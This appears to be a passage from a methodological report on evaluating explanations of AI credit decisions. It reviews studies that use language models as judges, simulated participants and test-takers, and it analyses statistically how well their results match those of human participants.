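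A refused applicant needs to know what counted against her, whether the information was correct, and what would have changed the result. Predicting what the program will do with other people's applications is of little use to her. The comprehension test in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) includes questions of the kind she needs answered. Participants identify the two factors that most affected an applicant's score and, in some cases, name a single change that would bring the score to a given value.

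An applicant may know how to get a different result without knowing whether she has grounds to contest the original one. She may learn that lower repayments would have earned her the loan but not notice that the lender counted one of her debts twice. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, the lender could give participants an applicant's true records and the program's decision, and put an error in half of the cases. Participants would say whether they would object and why. The results should include how many valid objections they missed and how many decisions they challenged without good reason.

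## Language models as raters of explanations

Testing whether refused applicants can spot errors in their records takes real applicants and weeks of work. The lender's developers instead used simulated evaluators to rate the explanations, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). The method involves several choices, each of which can change the score.

### The procedure

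Developers choose a model and a temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary from run to run. They then write a persona, a short description of the person whose view the model should take. They paste the decision, the explanation and some background below the persona, followed by the question, the rating scale and the answer format. They send this prompt once or several times for each explanation and average the ratings.

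In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods on eight questions, using a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers wrote personas for a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. The end-user persona begins "You are an end user with no technical background" and adds that this person wants a clear, simple explanation.

Differences between personas accounted for about 63% of the variance in ratings of overall understandability, and differences between explanation methods for about 14%. The end-user persona generally gave the lowest ratings. Developers could therefore probably raise an interpretability score more by rewriting two sentences of the prompt than by switching to a better explanation method.

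Other instructions can also change a model's ratings, as can the model version. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving user interfaces and approved 43% of those that people had rejected. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised kappa between the model and the majority of human judges from 0.40 to 0.48. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59, while kappa among human experts was 0.72. If the lender's developers added such a sentence or updated the model, the 87% could change even if applicants received the same 20 explanations.

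### Two models and 38 people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation*, compared GPT-4o and a small open model from Mistral with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. The task model was a neural network that sorts irises into two species by petal and sepal length and width. For each of six flowers, the judges saw its measurements and the average measurements of both species, along with either a LIME explanation, similar flowers with the network's outputs for them, or no explanation.

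The judges first predicted the species using only the explanation. They then rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues ran each model 38 times to match the number of people, using a temperature of 0.7.

Both models, like the people, rated a missing explanation lowest. The table shows the number of statements, out of five, on which each model's average rating differed significantly from the people's.

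| Explanation | GPT-4o and people differed | Mistral and people differed |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Similar flowers | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| None | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Neither model matched people across all three conditions. A developer would care most about the comparison between LIME and similar flowers. GPT-4o's ratings of the two differed significantly on all five statements and Mistral's on four, but the 38 people's ratings did not differ significantly on any. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would therefore have preferred one explanation without clear support from people's ratings.

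When two averages do not differ significantly, they may still be some way apart, especially if people's ratings vary widely. Wang and colleagues report *F*, a statistic that compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. With three conditions and 38 scores in each, the share of variance that the conditions account for is:

share = 2*F* / (2*F* + 111)

For understandability, the figure is 99% for GPT-4o, 50% for Mistral and 29% for people. GPT-4o's rating depended almost entirely on the kind of explanation it received, whereas people who saw the same explanation disagreed a good deal.

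The objective measure was accuracy in predicting the species. Both models differed significantly from people in all three conditions. Having an explanation affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's. The *F* for GPT-4o's accuracy was 1.00, the value that would result if all but one of its 114 scores were identical.

GPT-4o probably did not need the explanations. One flower had petals 5.6 cm long, and the background table gave average petal lengths of 4.3 cm for one species and 5.6 cm for the other. The explanations also pointed to the true species for all six flowers, so a rater could do well by identifying each iris from its measurements. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can help evaluate explanations but cannot yet replace human judges.

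Comparisons with models newer than GPT-4o are also mixed. In *XAI-Arena*, 48 people and GPT-5.4 rated four explanations of a program that predicts whether customers will leave a telephone company. The researchers averaged the ratings for each explanation on each of eight questions, and the 32 human averages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the model's. GPT-5.4's averages differed from people's by a mean of 0.87 points and were usually higher.

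Some of that correlation may come from differences between the questions rather than between the explanations. If people and the model both give higher marks for clarity than for help with decisions, their averages will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is best. For individual questions, the rank correlation was 1.00 for simplicity, 0.63 for overall interpretability and −0.89 for how far the explanation helped people act. Each of these figures comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24.

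*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* compared ratings from 14 models with those from 216 people on explanations of film recommendations. The models agreed moderately with people on the order of the explanations but poorly on the ratings themselves, and agreement depended on the size of the model and the question asked. These results support using models to choose between explanations more than they support using them to produce a publishable figure such as 87%.

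### Simulated users and simulated ratings

Soyarar, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Evaluation Methodology of Explanation Strategies*, simulated both the users and their ratings. They created 100 fictional film viewers by drawing ages, countries, languages, favourite genres and viewing habits from probability distributions, and used a formula to calculate each viewer's satisfaction with each film. For each viewer, they trained a decision tree to recommend films and built explanations from ready-made sentences about the tree's most important features.

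Three language models received each viewer's history, a recommendation and the explanation. They rated how convincing, easy to understand and accurate the explanation was on a scale from 0 to 10, and answered whether it would change the viewer's decision. Average ratings for ease of understanding ranged from 7.0 to 8.4, depending on the model and the amount of data about the viewer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the lowest of these ratings but was the most likely to answer that the explanation would change the decision.

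Only models rated the explanations in Soyarar and colleagues' experiment. Their ratings were orderly, but without human ratings the experiment can't show whether real viewers would respond the same way. Soyarar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models evaluate explanations "much like human evaluators do", and mention human feedback only as future work.

The ratings may not reflect the quality of the explanations. Ratings for convincingness and accuracy rose with the amount of data about a viewer, but so did the share of correct recommendations, from 40% for viewers with the least data to 88% for those with the most. The sample input in the prompt includes whether the viewer actually liked the film, so the models may have given higher marks to explanations of correct recommendations.

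### Why a model may rate differently from a reader

A language model has a great deal of background knowledge when it rates an explanation. In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 rated how closely each explanation reflected a program's real reasoning. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of program, but GPT-5.4 could not run the program. The explanation method accounted for 87% of the variance in the ratings. The ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.13) with a technical test that removes features in their claimed order of importance and measures how much the output changes.

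GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with measures of how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect SHAP doing better than LIME on both the ratings and the stability measures. GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings on what it learned about these methods in training, but this is conjecture, and testing it would require hiding the methods' names. A model might also read "Your repayments take up too much of your income" as a credit analyst does and fill in what an applicant doesn't know, which is plausible but also conjecture.

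Models also don't get tired or bored. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people and GPT-4o revise summaries of articles for a given audience. They excluded 18 of the 64 people who finished for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The remaining participants often just deleted sentences, whereas GPT-4o tended to rewrite even summaries that were already suitable. Refused applicants may similarly skim their letters, and a model that processes every word can't be used to find which sentences they miss.

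Language models may accept explanations that some readers find too long. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but the models rated about 90% of the explanations as brief enough, more than people did. The study did not compare short and long versions of the same explanation, so it doesn't show whether adding words would raise an explanation's score.

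A model may also favour its own writing. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* cites research in which models preferred answers from their own model family. If the lender used the same model to write and rate its explanations, this preference might have inflated its 87%, although the research did not concern explanations of credit decisions. Rating with a different model is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove preferences that the two models share.

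The small variation in GPT-4o's ratings of the iris explanations matters even when the average is right. Suppose 60% of refused applicants would rate an explanation 5 and the other 40% would rate it 2, for an average of 3.8. A model that gives a 4 every time comes close to this average, but its ratings don't show that 40% of applicants found the explanation unclear.

Different models can still disagree. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether highlighted passages justified a program's predictions about human-rights cases. A legal expert's judgments were stable, but the models often disagreed about the same document. Their agreement with the expert was mostly in the "fair" range, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small to estimate it reliably.

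### Whether a persona supplies a population

The lender's developers might try to get more variety by writing five personas, such as a young applicant with student debt and a retired one who has never used online banking. The ratings would probably differ, given how strongly personas affected GPT-5.4. But *XAI-Arena* averaged the model's ratings over all four personas before comparing them with people's, so the comparison cannot show whether the end-user persona rated as end users do, or whether the differences between personas were the right size.

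Two other experiments from 2026 compared simulated people with real ones. Neither involved explanations of AI decisions, so they show what can go wrong with simulated users but not how often it happens when they rate explanations.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied an AI agent that handles customer-service requests, such as changing an order. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person worked through four tasks with the agent. The researchers had already sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users. Their measure of error is:

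error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of people's attempts at that level. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Agent's success with people | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
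| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Part of each error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that failed a task five times out of five would probably not fail every time in another five runs, so simulated users would show some error even when compared with a second set of their own runs. This cannot explain the differences between groups, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. The gap in success between the two American dialects remained clear after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, and it was widest among people aged 55 and over (52% against 33%). Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

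The simulated users also used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% of people's. Replacing the model that played the user, while keeping the same agent, changed the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67% to 76%.

Seshadri and colleagues used one generic simulated user rather than a persona for each group. Their results show that a single simulated user represents some people better than others, but not that a tailored persona would fail. They cite earlier work where adding demographic descriptions to prompts had mixed results and sometimes produced stereotypes. In their own experiments, telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups, but they needed data from real people to discover that.

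In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, simulated and human users led to opposite conclusions. The researchers tested whether a system could learn a user's writing style from earlier revisions, so that later summaries would need less editing. With GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods needed only one revision to beat a system that did not learn. With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement during the session. The other did, but the researchers put little trust in that result because participants showed signs of fatigue. The researchers concluded that neither method was worth using.

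GPT-4o's revisions were more consistent than people's, which made its style easier to learn. They were also more extreme. When the audience was young children, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people. The human results are unreliable because each condition had only 8 to 13 people and the researchers had excluded more than half of those who finished. The prompt also described only the audience, not the person revising, so the experiment doesn't test detailed personas.

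Using five personas would give the lender more variety, but the developers would not know whether refused applicants vary in the same way. They would still have to decide how many applicants each persona represents, and they would need ratings from real applicants to check whether any persona rates explanations as those applicants do.

### If the ratings matched perfectly

If a future model predicted every applicant's rating exactly, the lender could replace its rating surveys with the model without losing information, but the lender would still be measuring only perceived understanding. The model would also reproduce people's overestimates of their own understanding, like those in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues.

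In the study of film recommendations, neither people nor language models reliably detected false statements in the explanations. If both give such explanations high marks, agreement between them goes up. A model that noticed the false statements and gave those explanations lower marks would agree less with people, but its ratings would be more useful to an applicant who has to rely on the letter.

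## Language models in the place of study participants

Language models can also complete an entire user study, making the predictions and decisions as well as the ratings. Researchers then check whether the models' answers lead to the same conclusions as people's. Reaching the same conclusions is easier than matching people's ratings, because a model that rates every explanation half a point too high can still rank them correctly.

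### Repeating one experiment

According to Kenny and colleagues, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of AI explanations to use language models in place of participants. It repeated an experiment that Celar and Byrne ran with 177 people in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (2023).

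In that experiment, an app decided whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Another read causal explanations, for example that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. Two other groups read the same kinds of explanation from an app that decided whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases used the same numbers as the alcohol cases but labeled them with unfamiliar names.

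Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases, without explanations, and rated their confidence in each prediction. Celar and Byrne ran three statistical tests on each of the three measures:

| Test | Helpfulness | Correct predictions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or causal | Counterfactual higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
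| Alcohol or chemicals | Alcohol higher | Alcohol higher (66% to 56%) | Alcohol higher |
| Effect of wording depends on topic | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave the same cases and questions to seven models. The two best, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the nine conclusions. GPT-4o mini's answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test, so the researchers avoid strong conclusions about it. All seven models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Qwen 2 72B matched all three conclusions about predictions, but its confidence ratings differed noticeably from people's, mainly for the chemicals. The researchers suggest that models are trained to answer specific questions and are worse at imitating subjective judgments such as confidence.

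The best models matched six of the nine human conclusions, only slightly more than random answers would. Five of the human results were not significant, and participants who answered at random would usually produce no significant differences. Judged on significance alone, they would therefore match five of the nine conclusions, including two of the three about predictions. The best models were also the best of seven, and a developer with no human results for comparison cannot know which model to pick.

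The models answered questions in two set-ups. In one, they could see their earlier questions and answers, as a person would remember them. In the other, they answered each question separately, with the 16 explained cases pasted in as examples before each prediction. Seeing the earlier questions and answers made the results more variable but generally brought them closer to people's.

The researchers also compared treating each run as a separate participant with treating the average of several runs as one participant. Averaging improved the match with the human study in 11 of 14 comparisons (seven models, each with and without memory) and left the other three unchanged.

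Averaging several runs for each simulated participant reduces random variation, which can make a small difference statistically significant. Suppose a model's ratings differ by 0.2 points between two groups of 45 simulated participants, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant. If each simulated participant is instead the average of ten independent runs, the same difference is 3.8 standard errors. The number of runs per participant can therefore determine whether a simulated study finds an effect, and the human study provides no basis for choosing that number.

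Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated only one study, which compared two similar kinds of explanation, and that the models may have seen it in training. They also repeated only the first of Celar and Byrne's experiments. In the second, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app's decisions more often than those who had read causal ones, a difference that even a perfect simulation of the first experiment would not have revealed.

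### Five studies and fourteen models

Kenny and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 14 models and adaptations of five human studies. They ranked the explanations in each study by the models' average results. In four of the studies, they compared this ranking with people's using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

The first study, *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), taught 127 people to predict the decisions of an earlier version of the alcohol app. For each of 40 cases, participants guessed the app's decision and then saw the right answer with a counterfactual explanation, a causal explanation or a plain description of the outcome. They then predicted its decisions for 40 new cases without feedback. Over both phases, 63.6% of predictions were correct with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal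 explanations and 59.0% with descriptions.

Language models have probably learned the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a new rule with five unnamed features. The models saw five labelled examples and answered 300 new questions for each kind of explanation. In the counterfactual condition, each example came with an altered version that had the opposite outcome. This gave the models ten labelled cases instead of five, which might be enough to make counterfactual explanations rank first.

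The second study tested whether explanations help people improve a program. In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), healthcare professionals adjusted the training data of a program that predicts diabetes. One dashboard described the data, another showed which factors and rules the program used, and a hybrid showed both. About 89% of participants with the hybrid improved the program's accuracy, compared with 59% for the data dashboard and 40% for the dashboard of factors and rules. The language models received similar information as text, plus an image when the dashboard described the data. They had five attempts to choose better training data, and only the best one counted.

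Kenny and colleagues also used an experiment by Valerie Chen and others, in which people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants did best when they saw an AI's recommendation with similar examples, next best without AI help, and worst when the recommendation came with a list of influential features. The original cases were unavailable, so Kenny's team reconstructed them, with an AI that was right about 62.5% of the time.

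In the fourth study, by Herlocker et al., people read explanations for a film recommendation and rated how likely they were to watch the film. The models rated six of the original 21 explanations. In the last study, by Tominaga et al., people in Japan imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated how willing they would be to follow plans for getting it. The models rated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants from a German dataset.

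| Study | What the models ranked or rated | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 6 explanations | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Teaching | 3 explanations | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Income decisions | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improving a program | 3 dashboards | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Refused loans | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |
| Average of the five | | 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.88 |

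The result for refused loans comes closest to the lender's situation, but it does not measure agreement with people. Kenny and colleagues calculated how large a change each plan required and correlated this with how willing the models were to carry out the plan. A positive figure in the table means that models preferred plans with smaller changes. People also preferred smaller changes, but only moderately, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like people than one with 0.5. Without this study, the average would be 0.68.

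The film study has the highest average, partly because one explanation was much less persuasive than the rest. On a seven-point scale, people's average ratings were between 4.93 and 5.25 for five of the six explanations and 3.94 for the sixth. A model that ranked the sixth explanation last and the other five at random would have an average correlation of 0.43 with people's ranking. Most models did considerably better.

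Choosing a model is difficult. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average, 0.88, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 at 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.61. Persona descriptions don't remove such differences. According to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), Liu et al. gave several models the same descriptions of economists and laypeople and got significantly different patterns of answers.

### Where the simulations failed

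The models agreed least with the human rankings on improving the diabetes program. Twelve of the 14 correlations were positive, but only five had an interval entirely above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had correlations of −0.5, although both had reproduced the human rankings for teaching and income decisions perfectly.

Kenny and colleagues had a language model review the fourth attempt in 420 of the runs. It classified 21% of the responses as contradicting the numbers or rules in the prompt, and 16% as misusing the results of earlier attempts. These errors do not seem to explain the failure, since attempts with contradictions set a new best accuracy about as often as those without (9.1% and 9.6%).

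The feedback was coarse. Each attempt was scored on only 116 patients, so one more correct prediction raised the accuracy by 0.86 percentage points. Of the 40 attempts that set a new best, 19 did so by exactly one more correct prediction. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the models used them to choose their next attempt.

The table omits another failure. Valerie Chen and others had also asked people to identify someone's profession from a short biography. The language models did this so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their accuracy. Kenny and colleagues therefore based the main result on income decisions and reported the biographies separately. They disclose this choice, but the average of 0.65 still leaves out a task on which the method failed.

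Simulated participants can be too accurate in other fields as well. *UnexpectedParrots* mentions a "hyper-accuracy distortion" that Aher et al. found when they used models to repeat classic experiments. As with GPT-4o and the irises, a participant who already knows the answer cannot show whether an explanation helps.

### When the order survives

Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a model ranks two explanations correctly even though its scores are wrong. Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be people's average scores for the two explanations, *M*₁ and *M*₂ the model's averages, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the model's errors, so that *M*₁ = *H*₁ + *e*₁ and *M*₂ = *H*₂ + *e*₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

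*M*₁ − *M*₂ = (*H*₁ − *H*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

If people score the first explanation higher, *H*₁ − *H*₂ is positive. The model's difference must then also be positive as long as the errors differ by less than the human scores do:

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < *H*₁ − *H*₂

An error that affects both explanations equally cancels out, however large it is. Suppose refused applicants give two versions of the lender's explanations average ratings of 3.8 and 3.5. Three models might rate them as follows:

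| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Second version | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Errors | | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Order | First is better | Kept | Reversed | Kept |

Model A's errors on the two versions differ by only 0.1, less than the 0.3 gap between the human ratings, so its ratings favour the right version. But the developers would report the first version as 92% interpretable (4.6 / 5), while people's ratings give 76%. Model B's errors differ by 0.4, more than the human gap, and its ratings favour the wrong version. This could happen if, for example, Model B had written the second version and rated its own style more highly.

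Model C's errors differ by 0.6, so it does not meet the condition, but it still gets the order right because the errors favour the version that people prefer. It would make the developers think the improvement was three times as large as it is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found both kinds of result in a study of how accurate people think political headlines are. Some models reproduced the directions of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

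The developers cannot check the condition using the model's ratings alone, because both sides of it depend on people's scores. They might be able to estimate how much the errors usually differ from earlier comparisons with people. If the difference is rarely more than 0.4, a gap of 1.0 between the model's ratings implies a human gap of 0.6 to 1.4, so the order is probably correct. A gap of 0.2 would leave the order uncertain.

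Language models should find it easier to reproduce large differences between human participants' responses to two conditions than small ones, and Kenny and colleagues found some evidence of this. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the share of models that got the order right tended to rise with the size of the human difference (rank correlation 0.54). Fourteen of the pairs come from the film study and reuse the same six averages, so this is weaker evidence than 26 independent comparisons. The correlation still suggests that models are better suited to comparing a counterfactual explanation with none than to choosing between two similar wordings of "Your repayments take up too much of your income".

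### What a ranking of three can show

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in only six orders. If *d* is the difference between a condition's place in the human ranking and its place in the model's, the rank correlation for three conditions is 1 − Σ*d*²/4. The table shows the possible values when people rank the conditions A, B, C, and how many of the 14 models had each value.

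| Correlation | Model's order | Expected if 14 models ordered at random | Teaching | Income decisions | Improving a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | 2.3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | ACB or BAC | 4.7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| −0.5 | BCA or CAB | 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | CBA | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The remaining model in the income study tied two conditions and scored 0.87.)

Half of all random orders of three explanations have a correlation of 0.5 or more, and one in six is perfect. A single model's score of 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence that it can stand in for people. The model may not even have picked the best explanation, since the order BAC scores 0.5 when the reference order is ABC.

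In each of the three studies, at least 12 of the 14 models had positive correlations. If the models had chosen their orders independently and at random, the chance of this in any one study would be less than 1%. But the models answered the same questions after seeing the same examples, and they probably share many errors, as Kohli's nine models did. If all 14 behaved like a single model, positive correlations in all three studies would happen by chance one time in eight. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases.

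The human rankings are also uncertain. In the teaching study, the gaps between neighbouring conditions were only 2.2 and 2.4 percentage points. With 41 or 43 people per group and a standard deviation in accuracy of 8 or 9 points, each gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Warren and colleagues found a significant difference only between counterfactual explanations and descriptions. Causal explanations did not differ significantly from either.

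If the true averages were 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, a second study of the same size would produce the same order about 79% of the time. But the true averages are unknown, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 63%. Even a second group of real people might therefore fail to match the ranking that Kenny and colleagues treat as correct. For the diabetes program, the hybrid was clearly best, but the order of the other two dashboards is similarly uncertain because they did not differ significantly (p = 0.102).

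This uncertainty could have made the models look better or worse than they are. A model that scored 0.5 may have swapped two conditions that are equally good for people, and a model that scored 1 may have matched a ranking that arose by chance in the original sample. Kenny and colleagues treat the human ranking as fixed, so their intervals include only the variation in the models' answers. Using the original participants' data to resample both rankings would give wider and more realistic intervals.

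### Stable rankings

Kenny and colleagues also examined how many answers a model needs to give before its results stabilize. They repeatedly drew samples from each model's existing answers and checked how often two explanations ranked in the same order as in the full data. For the loan study, they checked how often the correlation kept its sign. On average, the samples agreed with the full data 93.4% of the time with 100 answers and 96.7% with 300. They suggest 100 answers as a practical starting point.

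The 93.4% figure compares a model's ranking with the same model's ranking from all its answers, so it measures the model's reliability, not its agreement with people. Gemma 4 31B settled fastest, but its average correlation with the human results was 0.60, below the overall average. In the teaching study it scored 0.5 with an interval from 0.5 to 0.5, so it made a similar mistake in nearly every sample.

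The method also makes high agreement likely for large samples. The samples are drawn from the same answers that define the full ranking, so larger samples eventually reproduce that ranking unless two explanations are tied. The income study had only 26 blocks of cases, so a sample of 300 blocks uses each one about 12 times. The analysis can show that 20 answers are too few, but not that 300 new answers would give the same ranking.

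Kenny and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by replacing one to five words in each teaching prompt with near-synonyms. GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same for 148 of 150 combinations of question and explanation. This suggests that small changes in wording matter little, but the change of persona in *XAI-Arena* was much larger and had a much larger effect.

### From simulated ratings to people's comprehension

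Both projects compared each kind of simulated answer with the same kind of human answer, except in the loan study, which has no direct comparison with people. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared simulated helpfulness ratings and predictions with those people gave. Kenny and colleagues compared, for example, how accurate models and people were after teaching. Neither project tested whether a simulated rating of how understandable an explanation is predicts how well people understand the task model after reading the explanation.

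The original human studies give reasons to doubt that it would. Warren and colleagues measured satisfaction and trust as well as accuracy, using sums of several ratings:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were least satisfied with the causal explanations, but predicted slightly better with them than with plain descriptions. A model that reproduced the satisfaction ratings exactly would have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with people's accuracy. The differences between causal explanations and descriptions could be due to chance on all three measures. But people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual than with causal explanations, while their accuracy with the two did not differ significantly.

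Celar and Byrne found the same pattern when they asked about each explanation separately. People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but did not predict the app's decisions any better with them. In *EXMOS*, the three groups did not differ significantly in either perceived or tested understanding, although participants with the hybrid dashboard improved the program more.

The lender's simulated evaluators might prefer "We would have accepted you with repayments of 700" to "Your repayments take up too much of your income". On this evidence, refused applicants might well share that preference, but the lender could not conclude that the first sentence would help them predict its program's decisions better than the second.

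## Language models that take the comprehension test

Instead of using ratings, the lender's developers could have a program take the prediction test. This method, called automated simulatability, scores the program on how many of the task model's outputs it predicts correctly. But the score reflects the explanation only if the program could not have made the same predictions without it.

### Agents that start from nothing

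*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, in which the test-taker is a small machine-learning model called an agent. The agent receives what a participant in a user study would see, such as the facts of a case and an explanation. It learns from labelled examples to answer the study's question, then answers it for new cases. The researchers train a separate agent for each kind of explanation. If the agent that gets LIME explanations does better than the one that gets none, LIME explanations contain information that helps answer the question.

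Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a program's output, for which they used Hase and Bansal's human results for the income data. The second was to say whether the output would rise if one input feature rose. The third was to detect whether a program had learned from faulty data, in which the average age of 38 replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners. For the last two tasks, they recruited 20 people per condition online, who each answered 15 questions with feedback and then 15 without.

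| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Effect of raising a feature | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| Detect faulty data | Outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |
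| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |

(SHAP calculates Shapley values. A GAM is a program that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation.)

When an explanation gave agents a large advantage, it also helped people. LIME was by far the best explanation for the second task but of little use for the third, so a result from one task is weak evidence about an explanation method in general. Small differences between agents did not carry over to people. In the second task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between agents and not to treat an agent's accuracy as a prediction of people's accuracy.

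People's results with SHAP suggest one reason for the mismatch. Their whole interval, 35% to 48%, is below the 50% expected from guessing, so some people may have been misled, though the paper treats the result as no better than guessing. A positive SHAP value looks as if it means "more of this would raise the output", which it does not necessarily mean, and an agent does not start with that expectation.

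The first task is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The agents saw the explanation of the case they had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal withheld it from students in the forward test to prevent label leakage. The explanations may therefore have given away the answer, which could partly account for the perfect score with LIME.

SimEvals are best at ruling explanations out. If an agent can't find anything useful in an explanation after 1,000 examples, a person reading 15 probably won't either. A good result is less informative, because an agent can pick up patterns that no reader would notice. If the lender's refusal letters all happened to be slightly longer than its acceptance letters, an agent could learn to predict decisions from their length. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to include in a user study, which is still necessary.

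### ConSim

A language model can take the test from a prompt, without further training. But it has already learned much about loans, films and professions, so it may not need the explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as test-takers to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a program by patterns in its internal activity. Each pattern, or concept, comes with a few words that activate it strongly.

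One task model read short biographies and assigned each a profession. In the sample prompt, a concept with the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth" counts in favour of "dentist", as anyone would expect, but so does a concept with the words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The second association is the kind of information a simulation test should reward, because nobody could work it out from knowing what dentists do.

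A test has three phases. The language model first receives the task and the possible classes, then studies examples with the program's outputs, and finally predicts the outputs for new texts. Explanations can appear in the first two phases but never in the third, where they might give away the answer. Poché and colleagues used five kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Task and class names | 20 examples with outputs | Important concepts for each class | Important concepts for each example |
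|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baseline with examples | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Class concepts only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Class concepts and examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The score is the share of 20 new texts for which the language model's answer matches the program's output. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose the texts so that the program had misclassified half of them.

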